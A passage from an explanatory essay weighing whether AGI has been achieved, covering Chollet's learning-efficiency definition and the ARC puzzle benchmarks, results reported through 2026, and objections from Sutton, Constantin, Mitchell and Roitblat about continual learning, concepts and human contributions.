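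These results also all come from one field. The AGI Society lists a wider range of scores that OpenAI reported for Astra in September 2026. They include 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests the use of ordinary computer software, and 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests command-line work. Astra also did well on ARC-AGI-3, whose games come without instructions and bear more directly on unfamiliar tasks. The AGI Society warns against adding up the achievements of different systems, since Astra did not produce the Navier–Stokes proof.

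### Judging machines as we judge people

Uneven scores like these would be a serious objection if general intelligence meant being good at everything. In February 2026 the journal Nature published a comment by four academics who argue that it doesn't. Eddy Keming Chen is a philosopher, Mikhail Belkin a computer scientist, Leon Bergen a linguist and computer scientist, and David Danks works on philosophy and data science. Johnson quotes Chen's summary: "insofar as individual humans possess general intelligence, current LLMs do too". (LLMs are large language models.)

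Chen and colleagues base their argument on holding machines and people to the same standard. We credit ordinary people with general intelligence even though nobody can do every intellectual task and everyone makes mistakes. We cannot look inside their heads, so we rely on evidence that accumulates as we listen to them and watch them solve problems. Chen and colleagues sort such evidence into three tiers, from lowest to highest: basic literacy and adequate conversation; expert performance, such as gold-medal results in olympiads and doctoral-level problem solving in several fields; and revolutionary scientific discovery, which very few people achieve. They judged that the best models of early 2026 had reached the first two tiers, and concluded that refusing to call those models generally intelligent would be a double standard.

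The same argument applies to learning, because nobody learns every new task without help or preparation. Children usually learn hide-and-seek from other children, and the person who learned Kalamang from a book already knew how to read, use a word list and understand a grammar. If either disqualified a learner, people would fail too. A fair test should compare AI with people who have similar help, as the Kalamang test did.

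This is right but incomplete, because it leaves open which people to compare AI with. In *Do we already have AGI?*, Todd applies a scale proposed by Google DeepMind, on which "expert" AGI has to reach the 90th percentile across a wide range of non-physical tasks. Even the 2025 update of that proposal put current systems at "emerging" AGI, below "competent". The scale also covers planning and judging one's own work, and an average over exam-like tests may not measure these abilities well.

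The philosopher Tim Maudlin objects to relying on behaviour at all. In a comment on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, he imagines a look-up table that holds a suitable reply to every possible typed input. The table would answer as well as a person but have no intelligence. Maudlin concludes that how a system produces its answers is relevant evidence, and that considering it isn't bias. Shoppers can recognise fruit at a glance, but they should look more closely if they know that someone has been making convincing fakes.

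Agüera y Arcas and Norvig had argued against this kind of objection in 2023. They said that if a system passes a well-constructed test, critics shouldn't also demand that it work in a particular way, and that critics who think passing isn't enough should improve the test. This is a reasonable reply for tests of learning, because a tester can invent rules after training has ended, and no lookup table of practical size could hold an answer for every rule someone might invent.

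But Maudlin's point about background knowledge does weaken the argument from parity, as an example in the 2023 essay shows. When a person passes a law exam, we can assume they have a range of related abilities. A model's developers may have tuned it narrowly to that type of question, so we can infer less from the same score. Most of the expert-tier evidence comes from established fields with a great deal of training material, so it can show that a model performs as well as people in those fields, but not that it would learn an unfamiliar kind of task as well as they would.

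Chen and colleagues also set aside part of what the dog does in the story. In a passage that Will Conner quotes in the Daily Nous discussion, they accept that current models don't form independent goals or start acting unprompted, but say that intelligence doesn't require autonomy. They compare the models to the Oracle of Delphi, which only had to answer when asked. Conner finds this much too quick, because general intelligence may require forming new goals in new situations. The oracle comparison works well enough if the question is only whether a system can learn a game once someone asks it to play, but it doesn't cover a pet that notices the children hiding and joins in.

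Critics often point out that children pick up concepts from a few examples, while language models need enormous amounts of text. Chen and colleagues don't think this slow learning counts against a system either. They argue in their Nature comment that a chess master who took ten years to reach a certain level plays just as well as one who took a single year. That is plainly true of chess skill, but the nine-year difference is probably the most useful thing to know about the two players when predicting which would learn an unfamiliar game faster.

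## The case that efficiency of learning is the test

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, François Chollet (2019) argued that a machine's high level of skill is weak evidence of its ability to learn, because its developers can supply the skill themselves. He proposed measuring how efficiently a system turns prior knowledge and new experience into skill at tasks it didn't know in advance.

### Two ways to buy skill

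Developers can give a program skill at a task by building in knowledge of that task, which Chollet calls "buying" skill. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 using methods its programmers had written for chess. The program and the lessons its makers learned from building it were of little use beyond similar board games.

Developers can also increase a system's skill by training it on more data. OpenAI's program Five learned the video game Dota 2 from 45,000 years of simulated play and beat top players. Once the public could play against it, people who weren't champions found reliable ways to beat it within days. It had also learned to play with only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters.

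Chollet's extreme case is similar to Maudlin's look-up table but more practical. The program stores situations together with good responses. Given a new situation, it finds the most similar stored one and copies the response. If developers can generate unlimited examples, as they can for any video game, they can make the program as skilful as they like without improving its ability to handle situations unlike the examples.

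Skill at chess, like success on the law exam, is better evidence of wider abilities in a person, who must have learned the game, than in a machine. Chollet concludes that a single task can demonstrate intelligence only if the task is to acquire skills across a broad range of unfamiliar tasks. He gives the same answer to people who complain that critics demand more whenever a machine succeeds.

### The definition

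In words, a system's intelligence is its efficiency at acquiring skill over some range of tasks, taking into account its priors, its experience and how far the tasks require it to generalise. Chollet's formula, with slightly simplified symbols, is:

*I* = average over tasks in the scope of [ω × θ × Σ Pr(*C*) × *GD* / (*P* + *E*)]

The *scope* is the set of tasks on which we compare learners. For each task, θ is the level of skill that counts as having learned it, and ω is the value we place on reaching that level. *C* is a curriculum, one possible course of practice with its situations, responses and feedback. The sum Σ covers every curriculum that brings the learner to θ and weights each by its probability, Pr(*C*), so a learner that reaches θ only half the time scores lower.

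The other three quantities come from algorithmic information theory, which measures information by the length of computer programs. H(*x*) is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces *x*, and H(*x* | *y*) is the length of the shortest program that produces *x* given *y* as input. *S* is the shortest program that performs the task to the required standard.

*P* stands for priors, the share of the solution already present in the system before practice begins:

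*P* = [H(*S*) − H(*S* | start)] / H(*S*)

*E* stands for experience. At each step of practice, it counts the information that would help with the task and that the learner doesn't yet have:

*E* = Σ [H(*S* | learner now) − H(*S* | learner now, new data)] / H(*S*)

*GD* is generalisation difficulty. Let *R* be the shortest program that would have performed perfectly during practice. Then *GD* is the share of the solution still missing when we have both *R* and the original system:

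*GD* = H(*S* | *R*, start) / H(*S*)

If the simplest behaviour that worked during practice is also good enough in the test, *GD* is zero. Chollet's example uses two points on a line, one at −0.75 labelled "false" and one at 0.15 labelled "true". The very short rule "everything above zero is true" fits both. But it gets a third point wrong, at −0.1, which is also "true". A longer program that kept both original points and copied the label of the nearer one would get it right. Novamente's programmers favoured short programs because long ones tended to memorise the lesson. Chollet's example shows the opposite risk, that the shortest program may discard information the learner will need later.

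Without the averaging and weighting, the formula is roughly

skill × generalisation ÷ (priors + experience).

### Two dogs, and a third

Suppose two virtual dogs reach the same standard at hide-and-seek, one after 20 games and the other after 20,000. The numbers here are invented. The shortest program that plays well enough is 1,000 bits long, and both dogs begin with 400 bits of it, such as knowing that objects still exist when out of sight, so *P* is 0.4. They practise in the house but are tested in a garden. The simplest behaviour that would have won every indoor game leaves out 300 bits of what they need there, so *GD* is 0.3. We can set skill and value to 1 for both dogs.

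Each game offers about 30 bits of useful information that the dog doesn't yet have. The quick dog absorbs all of it, so 20 games supply the missing 600 bits and *E* is 0.6. The slow dog absorbs almost none of it, so nearly the same 30 bits are new to it in the next game. Over 20,000 games that adds up to 600,000 bits, and *E* is 600.

A third dog starts with 950 of the 1,000 bits, which its company has already loaded from its servers, so it needs only about two games. But its *GD* can't be greater than 0.05, the share of the solution that was missing at the start.

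| | Quick dog | Slow dog | Preloaded dog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games needed | 20 | 20,000 | 2 |
| Priors (*P*) | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.95 |
| Experience (*E*) | 0.6 | 600 | 0.05 |
| Generalisation difficulty (*GD*) | 0.3 | 0.3 | at most 0.05 |
| *GD* / (*P* + *E*) | 0.3 | 0.0005 | at most 0.05 |

The quick dog scores about 600 times as high as the slow one. It also scores at least six times as high as the preloaded dog, even though the preloaded dog needed only a tenth as much practice, so counting games is not enough. The count would also be wrong for a dog that had mastered hide-and-seek by game 20 and played another 19,980 games for fun, because games that teach it nothing new add nothing to *E*.

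### Grades of generalisation

Chollet also sorts systems by how far they can generalise beyond what they have encountered. A program that plays noughts and crosses by checking every possible position doesn't generalise at all, because it already covers every position that could arise. Local generalisation, or robustness, means handling new examples of a known task, such as telling cats from dogs in unfamiliar photographs or, for a virtual dog, fetching a ball of a different colour.

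Broad generalisation, or flexibility, is the ability to handle a whole category of related tasks, including situations the system's makers couldn't have foreseen. A robot that could walk into any kitchen and make coffee would have it. In 2019 Chollet doubted that even the most advanced AI had reached this level. Extreme generalisation is the ability to handle entirely new tasks that share only abstract features with those encountered before. He attributed it only to humans and possibly other intelligent species.

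It also matters whether the task is new to the developer. If an engineer foresees hide-and-seek and writes a routine for it, the first game is new to the dog but not to the engineer. Chollet wants tests to measure *developer-aware generalisation*, the ability to handle what neither the system nor its developer has encountered. He didn't accept new levels of a game as such a test when the developers had the program that generates the levels, because they could produce as much practice material as they wanted. By that reasoning, AdA's 1,000 generated test tasks also measured local generalisation, although XLand's generator was unusually broad.

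### Puzzles made of coloured squares

Chollet's paper came with a test, now called ARC-AGI-1. It had 1,000 puzzles: 400 for training, 400 for public evaluation and 200 that he kept private. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of grids, 3.3 on average, in which a hidden rule turns the first grid into the second. The test-taker gets a new first grid and must construct the second one exactly, including its size. Grids go up to 30 by 30 squares and use ten colours. The original rules allowed three attempts.

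Here is a small invented puzzle, similar to one of Chollet's, where 0 is an empty square, 2 is red and 5 is grey:

```
Example 1               Example 2           Test
2 0 0 5     0 0 2 5     0 2 0     0 0 0     5 0 0 0 2
0 0 0 5  →  0 0 0 5     0 0 0  →  0 0 0     5 0 0 2 2  →  ?
0 0 0 5     0 0 0 5     0 0 0     0 2 0     5 0 0 0 0
                        5 5 5     5 5 5
```

The first example fits the rule "red moves right", but in the second example red moves down. In both cases red moves towards the grey wall until it touches, so in the test it should move left. Most people would slide the three red squares as one piece, which gives 5 0 2 0 0 in the top row, 5 2 2 0 0 in the middle row and no change in the bottom row. If each square moved separately, the top row would be 5 2 0 0 0. The examples never show a piece of more than one square, so the solver has to supply the idea that connected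 squares form an object.

That idea belongs to what psychologists call *core knowledge*, a small set of assumptions that humans seem to be born with or learn very early. Chollet lists four kinds for ARC: objects hold together, persist and affect each other by contact; some things act towards goals; small numbers can be counted and compared; and space has basic properties such as inside, outside and symmetry. The puzzles use no words or pictures of real things. People wrote most of them by hand, so that nobody could solve the whole set by working out how one program generated it.

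The human results depend heavily on who takes the test. According to *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)*, two people who tried the original private puzzles scored 97% and 98% and together solved every puzzle, but they were probably not typical. A separate study of 1,729 people recruited online found average scores of 76% on the training puzzles and 64% on the public evaluation puzzles. For 99% of the public evaluation puzzles, at least one of about ten people found the solution. People are therefore well able to solve this kind of puzzle, but a score of 85% is better than the average person's.

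ARC-AGI-2 appeared in March 2025 and kept the same format. It includes a puzzle only if at least two people solved it within two attempts. On average, nine or ten people tried each puzzle, so the standard is again what a group of people can solve rather than what one individual can.

### From unsolved to saturated

In 2019 Chollet thought that no existing machine-learning method could make meaningful progress on ARC, and progress was slow for five years. During the 2024 competition, the best score on the private ARC-AGI-1 puzzles rose from 33% to 55.5%. OpenAI's o3, a model trained to reason at length before answering, then scored 75.7% within a cost limit and 87.5% with about 172 times as much computing. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, announced the result as a breakthrough on its blog on 20 December 2024.

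ARC-AGI-2 lasted a much shorter time. ARC Prize (2025) reported that the year's best competition entry scored 24% on the private puzzles, at $0.20 per puzzle. The best commercial model it had verified, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 37.6% at $2.20 per puzzle. A system from the company Poetiq, which made Google's Gemini 3 Pro repeatedly check and revise its answers, scored 54% at about $30 per puzzle.

By 9 June 2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 89.2% on ARC-AGI-2, according to ARC Prize's *Results*. GPT-6.2 Astra, listed on 17 November, scored 98.5% and 95.8%. Ten entries from those months scored 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1, so that test is saturated.

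Those models run on their companies' own computers, while entries in the foundation's competition run offline on limited hardware. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition* set a target of 85% on the private puzzles for 2026. Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) reports that four teams passed it, based on the results released on 4 December. Yi-Chia Chen won with 91.25%, taking what EconoTimes' *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) describes as the first ARC-AGI Grand Prize. The winning score a year earlier was 24.03%.

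Chollet had suggested that a human-level ARC solver could learn a wide range of tasks from a handful of demonstrations. He called this highly speculative and said it might prove as wrong as the earlier hope that progress in chess would lead to broad abilities, especially if ARC had shortcuts. So either the systems of 2026 have a good deal of the ability he wanted to measure, or they scored well without it. Which is true depends largely on how one counts the knowledge and training they had before the test.

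### Is pretraining a prior or experience?

The formula gives very different results depending on when we say a language model's learning begins. If it begins with the first ARC example, pretraining belongs to the model's priors. *P* can't exceed 1, however much text the model was trained on, and irrelevant knowledge hardly counts. If learning begins with an untrained network, pretraining is experience, and a slow learner that encounters the same useful fact a thousand times may have an *E* in the hundreds, as the slow dog did.

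ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Series* defines prior knowledge as what a system knows about the kind of task before it encounters it, so pretraining counts mainly as prior knowledge. Pretraining then lowers the score chiefly through generalization difficulty (*GD*), because a model that already contains most of a solution has little left to work out. Nobody can say what share of an ARC solution a large model contains, so we can't use the definition to judge how impressive 95.8% is.

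Chollet's 2019 paper gives a simpler rule: researchers shouldn't use such a test on a system with more extensive priors than the test assumes. Read strictly, this rule would disqualify the leading commercial models and competition entries, but the foundation still ranks such systems. For example, *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry that scored 87.22% on the public leaderboard and starts from a pretrained model with 176 billion weights, compressed to run on four graphics cards.

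Some researchers do without pretraining. Hu, Cy and colleagues (2026), in *ARC Is a Vision Problem*, treated the puzzles as images and trained a network only on ARC data, with further training on each new puzzle's examples. Vakde, in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, describes a small network that trained from scratch in an hour and a half. Case and Danger, in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, used no neural network at all, but a search for short programs, guided by hand-written versions of core knowledge. Their program, AlexNot, needed 30 seconds of ordinary computing per puzzle. Some of the scores below come from public puzzles and others from hidden ones, so small differences mean little:

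| System | Starting point | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CompressARC (2025) | Blank network for each puzzle | 20% | 4% |
| Tiny Recursive Model (2025) | No pretraining | 45% | 8% |
| Network by Vakde (2026) | ARC puzzles only | 44% | 7% |
| Network by Hu and colleagues (2026) | ARC data only | 60.4% | not given |
| AlexNot (2026) | Hand-written core knowledge | not given | 13.33% |
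| 76-million-weight network (December 2026) | No pretraining | not given | 35.69% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November 2026) | Broad pretraining | 98.5% | 95.8% |

Vakde argues that ARC remains unsaturated as a test of learning from little data if one excludes language models and systems that rely on large amounts of synthetic training data. The table supports this for ARC-AGI-2. It can't show how much of the gap comes from pretraining, because the systems also differ enormously in size and compute. But on ARC-AGI-1, a system trained only on ARC data scored 60.4%, close to the 64% average for people recruited online, so pretraining isn't necessary for a fairly good score.

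In December 2025 ARC Prize accepted that reasoning models had shown some *fluid intelligence*, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, but held that their reasoning still depended on their existing knowledge. It also suspected that exposure to ARC-like data was helping them, but couldn't determine how much.

### What animals get from evolution

People don't start from nothing either. If trillions of words of pretraining count against a model's learning efficiency, someone could say that hundreds of millions of years of evolution should count against a child's, or a dog's. Chollet's formula leaves out the evolutionary process and counts only the useful knowledge an animal is born with. A defender of language models can fairly ask for the same treatment, with the finished model counted as a prior and the training that produced it left out.

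Chollet replies that evolution can pass on very little. Genes change slowly and can record only features of the world that affect survival and stay stable for a long time. Most core knowledge is ancient and shared with other species, so it can't include much that is specific to chess, algebra or coloured grids. People can also handle situations that none of their ancestors faced.

This is a good reason to treat the two differently on ARC, since a model's pretraining can contain thousands of similar puzzles and a genome can't. The reason is weaker for tasks that are absent from the training data. The adults who take ARC also draw on years of school, screens and puzzles, as well as their genes. Chollet admits that psychologists haven't settled which knowledge is innate, and that ARC may not capture that knowledge well.

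### A formula nobody can calculate

No procedure can calculate H(*x*) for every *x*. If one could, we could use it to write a program that goes through all strings of symbols in order and prints the first whose shortest program is longer than a million bits. But this program would itself be far shorter than a million bits, which is a contradiction. The lengths also depend slightly on the programming language, which could matter for short solutions.

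Exact scores, like those of the three dogs, therefore require invented numbers. Chollet wanted researchers to use approximations. He advised them to take systems with similar priors, fix a level of skill and see which system reaches it with less experience. He suggested estimating a puzzle's difficulty from how well people do on it. He also proposed an interactive version of the test, in which the test-taker could keep asking for new examples and the score would depend on how much feedback it needed. ARC-AGI-3 comes closer to this by counting the actions a system takes in unfamiliar games.

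ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* plots scores against cost per task and treats cost as a key measure of efficiency. Cost is useful to know, but it doesn't measure how efficiently a system learns. In 2019 Chollet listed efficiency in computing, time and energy as alternatives to efficiency in the use of information. A cheaper chip would reduce the cost of an answer without improving the learner, and cost per task doesn't show how much data the model was trained on.

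### No learner is best at everything

The formula averages over a scope of tasks that someone has to choose. Including every possible task would not remove the need to choose, because any two methods do equally well when averaged over all possible problems with equal weight. David Wolpert and William Macready proved this for search and optimisation in the 1990s, in what are called the *no-free-lunch theorems*.

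In a simple version, a child hides behind either the sofa or the curtain in each of four rounds, which gives 16 possible sequences. After the child has chosen the sofa three times, one dog looks behind the sofa again, expecting a habit, while another tries the curtain, expecting a change. Two sequences begin this way, one ending with the sofa and the other with the curtain. If all 16 sequences are equally likely, each dog is right half the time. The same holds after any other beginning, so no way of learning from earlier rounds can beat a coin toss across all 16. The first dog does better only if children tend to return to the same hiding place.

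A learner therefore needs assumptions that fit its world, and nobody can build a system that is better than every other at all conceivable tasks. Chollet concludes that "universal" intelligence is the wrong goal and that human intelligence is specialised. For example, people are very good at finding a short route through a few points on a map, but they do worse than a very simple rule of thumb at finding the longest one. They also solve puzzles far better in two dimensions than in three, and can hardly handle four. So he rejects attempts to rank all intelligence on one absolute scale and takes human tasks as the reference.

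The theorems are much less of an obstacle to the claims people actually make about AI. They weight all problems equally, so a world without any regularities counts as much as ours. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig limited their claim to information tasks that people can do, and the theorems don't rule out a machine that matches or beats people on all of those. Chollet himself sees no reason for human efficiency to be the upper limit.

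### Where Chollet's side stands now

ARC Prize, which Chollet co-founded, defines AGI as a system that can learn as efficiently as humans. In December 2024 he gave a more practical criterion, saying that AGI will have arrived when it is impossible to create tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. A year later, ARC Prize said that AGI had "not yet" arrived.

The practical criterion and the formula can give different results. Test-makers might be unable to find tasks that are easy for people but hard for a model with vast prior knowledge, even if the model had needed far more experience than a person to reach that level. That model would count as AGI under the practical criterion, though it might be a poor learner according to the formula. The practical criterion is easier to apply and harder to dispute, but it leaves out learning efficiency, which was part of what made the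 2019 definition distinctive.

The mathematical results of 2026 haven't persuaded the foundation to stop. Faisal describes its position as being that the results show AI can work exhaustively through open problems once someone has stated them formally. The foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027, with tasks that require new ideas instead of the application of known ones. Critics may well say that this changes the standard, since inventing ideas isn't obviously easy for ordinary people. Replacing a saturated test is consistent with what Chollet wrote in 2019, that ARC was unfinished and would need revision. But a test of invention will need a new human baseline, and if most people fail the test, a machine's failure won't show that it learns less efficiently than they do.

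## The case that it has not been achieved

Chollet and his supporters accept that the models of 2026 can solve his puzzles, but ask how much preparation the models needed. Other critics think something more basic is missing. Some say that current systems retain nothing they learn while in use, some that they have no real concepts, and some that people still do the hardest part of the work. A system could overcome one of these objections but not the others. For example, it might remember what it learned but still need people to do the hardest part of the work.

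### Nothing lasting is learned

Richard Sutton of the University of Alberta, a founder of reinforcement learning and winner of the 2024 Turing Award, thinks language models learn from the wrong thing. In *Richard Sutton*, a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said that a language model learns what a person would say in a situation, whereas an animal learns what happens when it acts, so it can check its expectations against events. A model will predict a user's reply if asked, but he said models "will not be surprised by what happens next", in the sense that the network doesn't change if the prediction is wrong.

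Patel objected that a model working on a mathematics problem can notice its approach is failing and start again, but this did not persuade Sutton. They disagreed partly about whether in-context learning counts as learning.

Sutton also says that language models have no goal, because predicting the next token doesn't change the world. This argument is much less convincing for models also trained by reinforcement learning to reach correct answers. Sutton accepts that a model can have the goal of finding a proof, but he thinks mathematics is closer to planning with known rules than to learning how an unfamiliar world behaves.

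Learning from experience doesn't need a teacher, or even frequent rewards. Sutton's own method, *temporal difference learning*, uses a running estimate V(*s*) of how well things will turn out from situation *s*, and corrects it after each step:

V(*s*) ← V(*s*) + α × [*r* + γ × V(*s*′) − V(*s*)]

As in the Atari formula, *r* is the reward just received, *s*′ is the new situation and γ is the discount. The step size α sets how much each correction changes the estimate. Suppose a chess program estimates its chance of winning at 0.5, captures a piece, and then estimates it at 0.6. The game isn't over, so *r* is 0, and with γ set to 1 the bracket comes to 0.1. If α is 0.1, the estimate for the earlier position rises from 0.50 to 0.51. The program can also use the 0.1 improvement to favour the capture, without waiting for the end of the game. A dog could learn to hide in a similar way, by noticing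 which moves made it more likely to stay hidden.

Sutton and his former student Khurram Javed think it is impossible to teach a model everything before release and so avoid all this. They explain why in Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, an interview from after they founded the company Oak Lab in July 2026. Their "big world hypothesis" is that the world is far more complex than any learner, if only because it contains other learners, so every learner has to use approximations and keep adjusting them to the part of the world it is in. Javed gives the example of people who can no longer walk because they have lost the sense of where their limbs are, but who can learn to walk again over two or three years by watching their feet.

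Patel's own version of the objection is about office work. In June 2025 he wrote on the website of his Dwarkesh Podcast (2025) that he had probably spent over a hundred hours building small language-model tools for producing the show. He concluded that large companies were holding back because it was hard to get humanlike work out of models, not because their managers were cautious. He thought the models lacked some fundamental abilities, and he put continual learning first. A human editor who hears on Monday that a clip cut off a guest's joke will probably be choosing better clips for other guests too by Friday. A model can follow a note about jokes, but someone has to write the note, and much of what an editor learns is difficult to put into words.

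A reply in the newsletter Interconnects called this "a systems problem rather than a learning problem". On this view, a model given enough of the right records would seem to adapt quickly, perhaps by 2027. Brockman said in September 2026 that notes had worked far better than people expected, which lends the view some support, although he gave no figures.

In 2025, Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, and his co-authors measured how far AI was from AGI, which they defined as an AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They divided this into ten abilities worth 10% each. GPT-5, then OpenAI's leading model, scored 57% overall and 0% for storing long-term memories. Hendrycks and his co-authors warned that letting a model read huge amounts of text at once can hide this lack of memory. The overall score can hide it too, since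 a system unable to store long-term memories could still reach 90%. The 0% applies only to GPT-5, and finding GPT-6 Astra's score would require a new test.

Sutton overstates the case when he says of language models that "the weights never change". In the same interview, Javed accepted that the company Cursor updates the weights of its code-completion model. Cursor does this in large batches, using data from many people. Updating on a single example from one person tends to damage what the network has already learned. Sutton calls this forgetting "totally curable" with the right algorithm, but that has to be tested in experiments on lasting learning.

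Sutton's argument implies that he should change his mind if a system gets better at an unfamiliar job from its own experience, keeps its old skills, and needs no new round of training from its developers. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) proposes a test that is easier to measure, which is to time how fast an AI masters a video game it has never seen. He considers this speed one of the main ways people still differ from current AI.

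### A changed forecast and an unchanged diagnosis

Patel has changed his forecast since September 2026. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) writes that earlier in the year he would have put superintelligence at least the better part of a decade away. On 13 November he expected AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030, and possibly as early as 2027. Developments in mathematics in 2026 were a large part of the reason. Like mathematics, AI research has many results that a computer can check, so he expects models to become very good at it and then to develop better models.

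But Patel hasn't withdrawn the objection. Eleven days later he said that models still lacked basic learning abilities and were worse than people at almost everything. He calls GPT-6 a narrow intelligence that can solve Millennium Prize problems but can't be his video editor. In 2025 he gave even odds that AI would learn on the job as easily as a person by 2032. His new forecast is much more optimistic, but it depends on future systems gaining the ability he says current models lack.

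In *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, Nathan Lambert (2026) accepts much of Patel's premise but doubts the result. He expects models to be superhuman at some kinds of engineering within a few years. He writes that this will make experiments far easier but won't make the models "dramatically different in nature".

According to 金's (2026) Chinese news report *强化学习之父*, Sutton told the World Artificial Intelligence Conference on 17 July 2026 that training on human data was reaching its limit and could not produce new knowledge. If he meant that no system built on a language model could discover anything, he was wrong, because OpenAI presented its Navier–Stokes proof that September.

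He probably meant something narrower. The Decoder reports that he was criticizing "ordinary" generative AI, which doesn't evaluate its own output as it runs. He exempted systems that can test their attempts, including AlphaProof in mathematics and Claude Code in programming. Mathematicians can check proofs step by step, so he could also exempt OpenAI's system. With these exemptions the prediction still holds, but it no longer covers many of the strongest systems in use. The exemptions also don't answer the complaint about lasting learning.

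Sutton's alternative doesn't exist yet either. Two days after the keynote, he presented a design called OaK, for "options and knowledge", in which an agent sets its own smaller problems and learns skills for solving them. 胡 (2026) reports in *图灵奖得主理查德·萨顿* that Sutton admitted that nobody can build it yet and that AGI may take another 5, 10 or even 20 years. He said this before the Navier–Stokes proof, which may have changed his mind.

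### Patterns without concepts

A system could remember everything and still have only a collection of patterns. In 2017 the writer Sarah Constantin argued that neural networks learned *percepts*, not *concepts*. A percept is a cluster of data points that are similar by some measure, such as images that look roughly like a stick figure. A concept stays the same when the description of the world changes. If a program learns to pick out people in 64-by-64-pixel images and its camera then switches to 128 by 128, every data point changes, but the concept of a person stays the same.

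Constantin's theoretical argument came from logic. Propositional logic joins whole statements, such as "Socrates is a man", with "and", "or" and "not". *Predicate logic* adds "for all" and "there exists", so that one can write

for all *x*: if *x* is a man, then *x* is mortal.

Probability theory copes well with the first kind of logic, but nobody knew a general way to give consistent probabilities to statements of the second kind. A calculation shows the difficulty. Suppose we have seen 999 men, all mortal, and started out thinking every possible rate of mortality equally likely. The probability that the next *N* men are also all mortal is then

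1000 / (1000 + *N*).

The probability that the next man is mortal is about 99.9%, but the probability that the next thousand men all are is only 50%, and for the next billion it is about one in a million. To calculate the probability that *all* men are mortal, we must know what counts as a man and how many men there are, but a camera supplies only pixels. Constantin then reasoned that neural networks are simplified probability models, so apart from gains in speed and scale, nobody could use them to solve a problem that nobody could solve with the full models.

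She also doubted that networks would find the solution without us. A robot learning to move around a room might, in principle, come to represent chairs and tables and work out that objects fall when dropped, without any human understanding how. But she thought the successes in image recognition had relied on what researchers already knew about vision. For example, they knew that natural images are mostly smooth, and had built networks to suit.

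A reply published at the time objected that she had shown only that people couldn't write concepts down as algorithms, which is no evidence that networks lack concepts. It asked which result would surprise her and offered some candidates. One network generated pictures of faces from lists of numbers. Researchers subtracted the average list for faces without glasses from the average list for faces with them, and used the difference to put glasses on a new face. Another network, trained only on flat pictures of faces, learned a setting that turned the head. A third learned to predict the next character in Amazon reviews, and one of its units tracked whether the reviewer was pleased.

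These are good examples of networks forming useful categories that nobody had specified, which Constantin doubted they could do. But they don't meet her definition of a concept. "Pleased reviewer" could be a cluster that happens to help predict reviews, and none of the examples included a test of whether the category persisted when the data was described differently.

Her argument from logic has a larger gap. A system can use general statements correctly without having a consistent probability for every one of them, as people do. The mathematical proofs of 2026 are full of "for all" and "there exists", and computers have checked many of these proofs line by line. GPT-6 Astra also keeps notes in symbols while playing unfamiliar games. These results contradict her practical prediction that networks like those of 2017 wouldn't lead to reasoning with general statements unless people first understood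 how concepts work. She could reply that later network designs were the breakthrough she had asked for. Her other observation still holds, since researchers can't yet fully explain how a network represents a concept.

### Right answer, wrong rule

Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, and her colleagues built a more direct test, ConceptARC. It uses the same coloured grids as ARC but groups the puzzles by concept, with ten for each of 16 concepts, such as "inside and outside" or "above and below". A solver that has grasped a concept should solve most of the puzzles in its group, while one that has learned a few patterns should solve only some.

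In 2025 the group gave these puzzles to reasoning models, including OpenAI's o3, and asked for both the finished grid and the rule in words. The researchers then judged whether each rule expressed the intended concept. This matters because a model can get the grid right using a different rule. Suppose a puzzle requires deleting the largest shape. A model usually receives the grid as digits, one for each colour. If the largest shape in every example also has the highest digit, "delete the highest digit" gives the right grids too. A test grid whose largest shape doesn't have the highest digit would expose the mistake, but the puzzle's author may not have thought to include one.

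When the models received the grids as text, the best of them were about as accurate as people, but their rules relied on such shortcuts considerably more often. When they received the grids as pictures, their accuracy fell sharply, though many of their stated rules still expressed the right concept and the models failed only in applying it. Accuracy alone can therefore overstate a model's understanding when the grids are text and understate it when they are pictures.

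This is better evidence than an argument about what networks could represent in principle, but it has two weaknesses. A model's stated rule, like a person's, may not be the one that produced its answer. The models tested also date from 2025, before scores on ARC-AGI-2 rose above 90%, and shortcuts may be rarer now. If a current model stated the intended rule as often as people do, and still solved the puzzles when they were changed to rule out every likely shortcut, very little of this objection would remain.

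### People do the hard part

Even a system with sound concepts might be finishing a job that people had nearly completed. In *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence*, Herbert Roitblat (2025) calls this dependence on people "anthropogenic debt". He lists 17 human contributions to what a language model does, including the training data, the network's layout, the choice of problems and the prompt. The machine's only contribution, by his count, is adjusting its weights.

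One of Roitblat's examples concerns Bongard problems, in which the solver sees two groups of six drawings and must say what all those in the first group have in common that those in the second lack. The answer could be any visual idea. In 2018 a developer, Kharagorgiev, got a neural network to do fairly well on a simplified version. He first trained it on a million images made from 24 kinds of drawing unit. He then showed it five drawings from each group and had it choose which of the two remaining drawings belonged with the first group, so it didn't have to state the idea. Kharagorgiev had turned an open question into a choice between two pictures, and Roitblat gives him most of the credit for the intelligence involved.

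Roitblat's deeper point is about finding the right way to see a problem. One example is whether 31 dominoes can cover a 64-square chequerboard after two opposite corners are cut off. A full board has over 12 million arrangements of dominoes, so trying them one by one could take a very long time. But opposite corners are always the same colour, so the cut board has 30 squares of one colour and 32 of the other. Every domino covers one red square and one black, so no arrangement can work. The same insight settles the question for bigger boards. Roitblat accepts that a language model can repeat this solution, which is widely available on the web, but he predicted that current models would fail on insight problems whose answers nobody knew.

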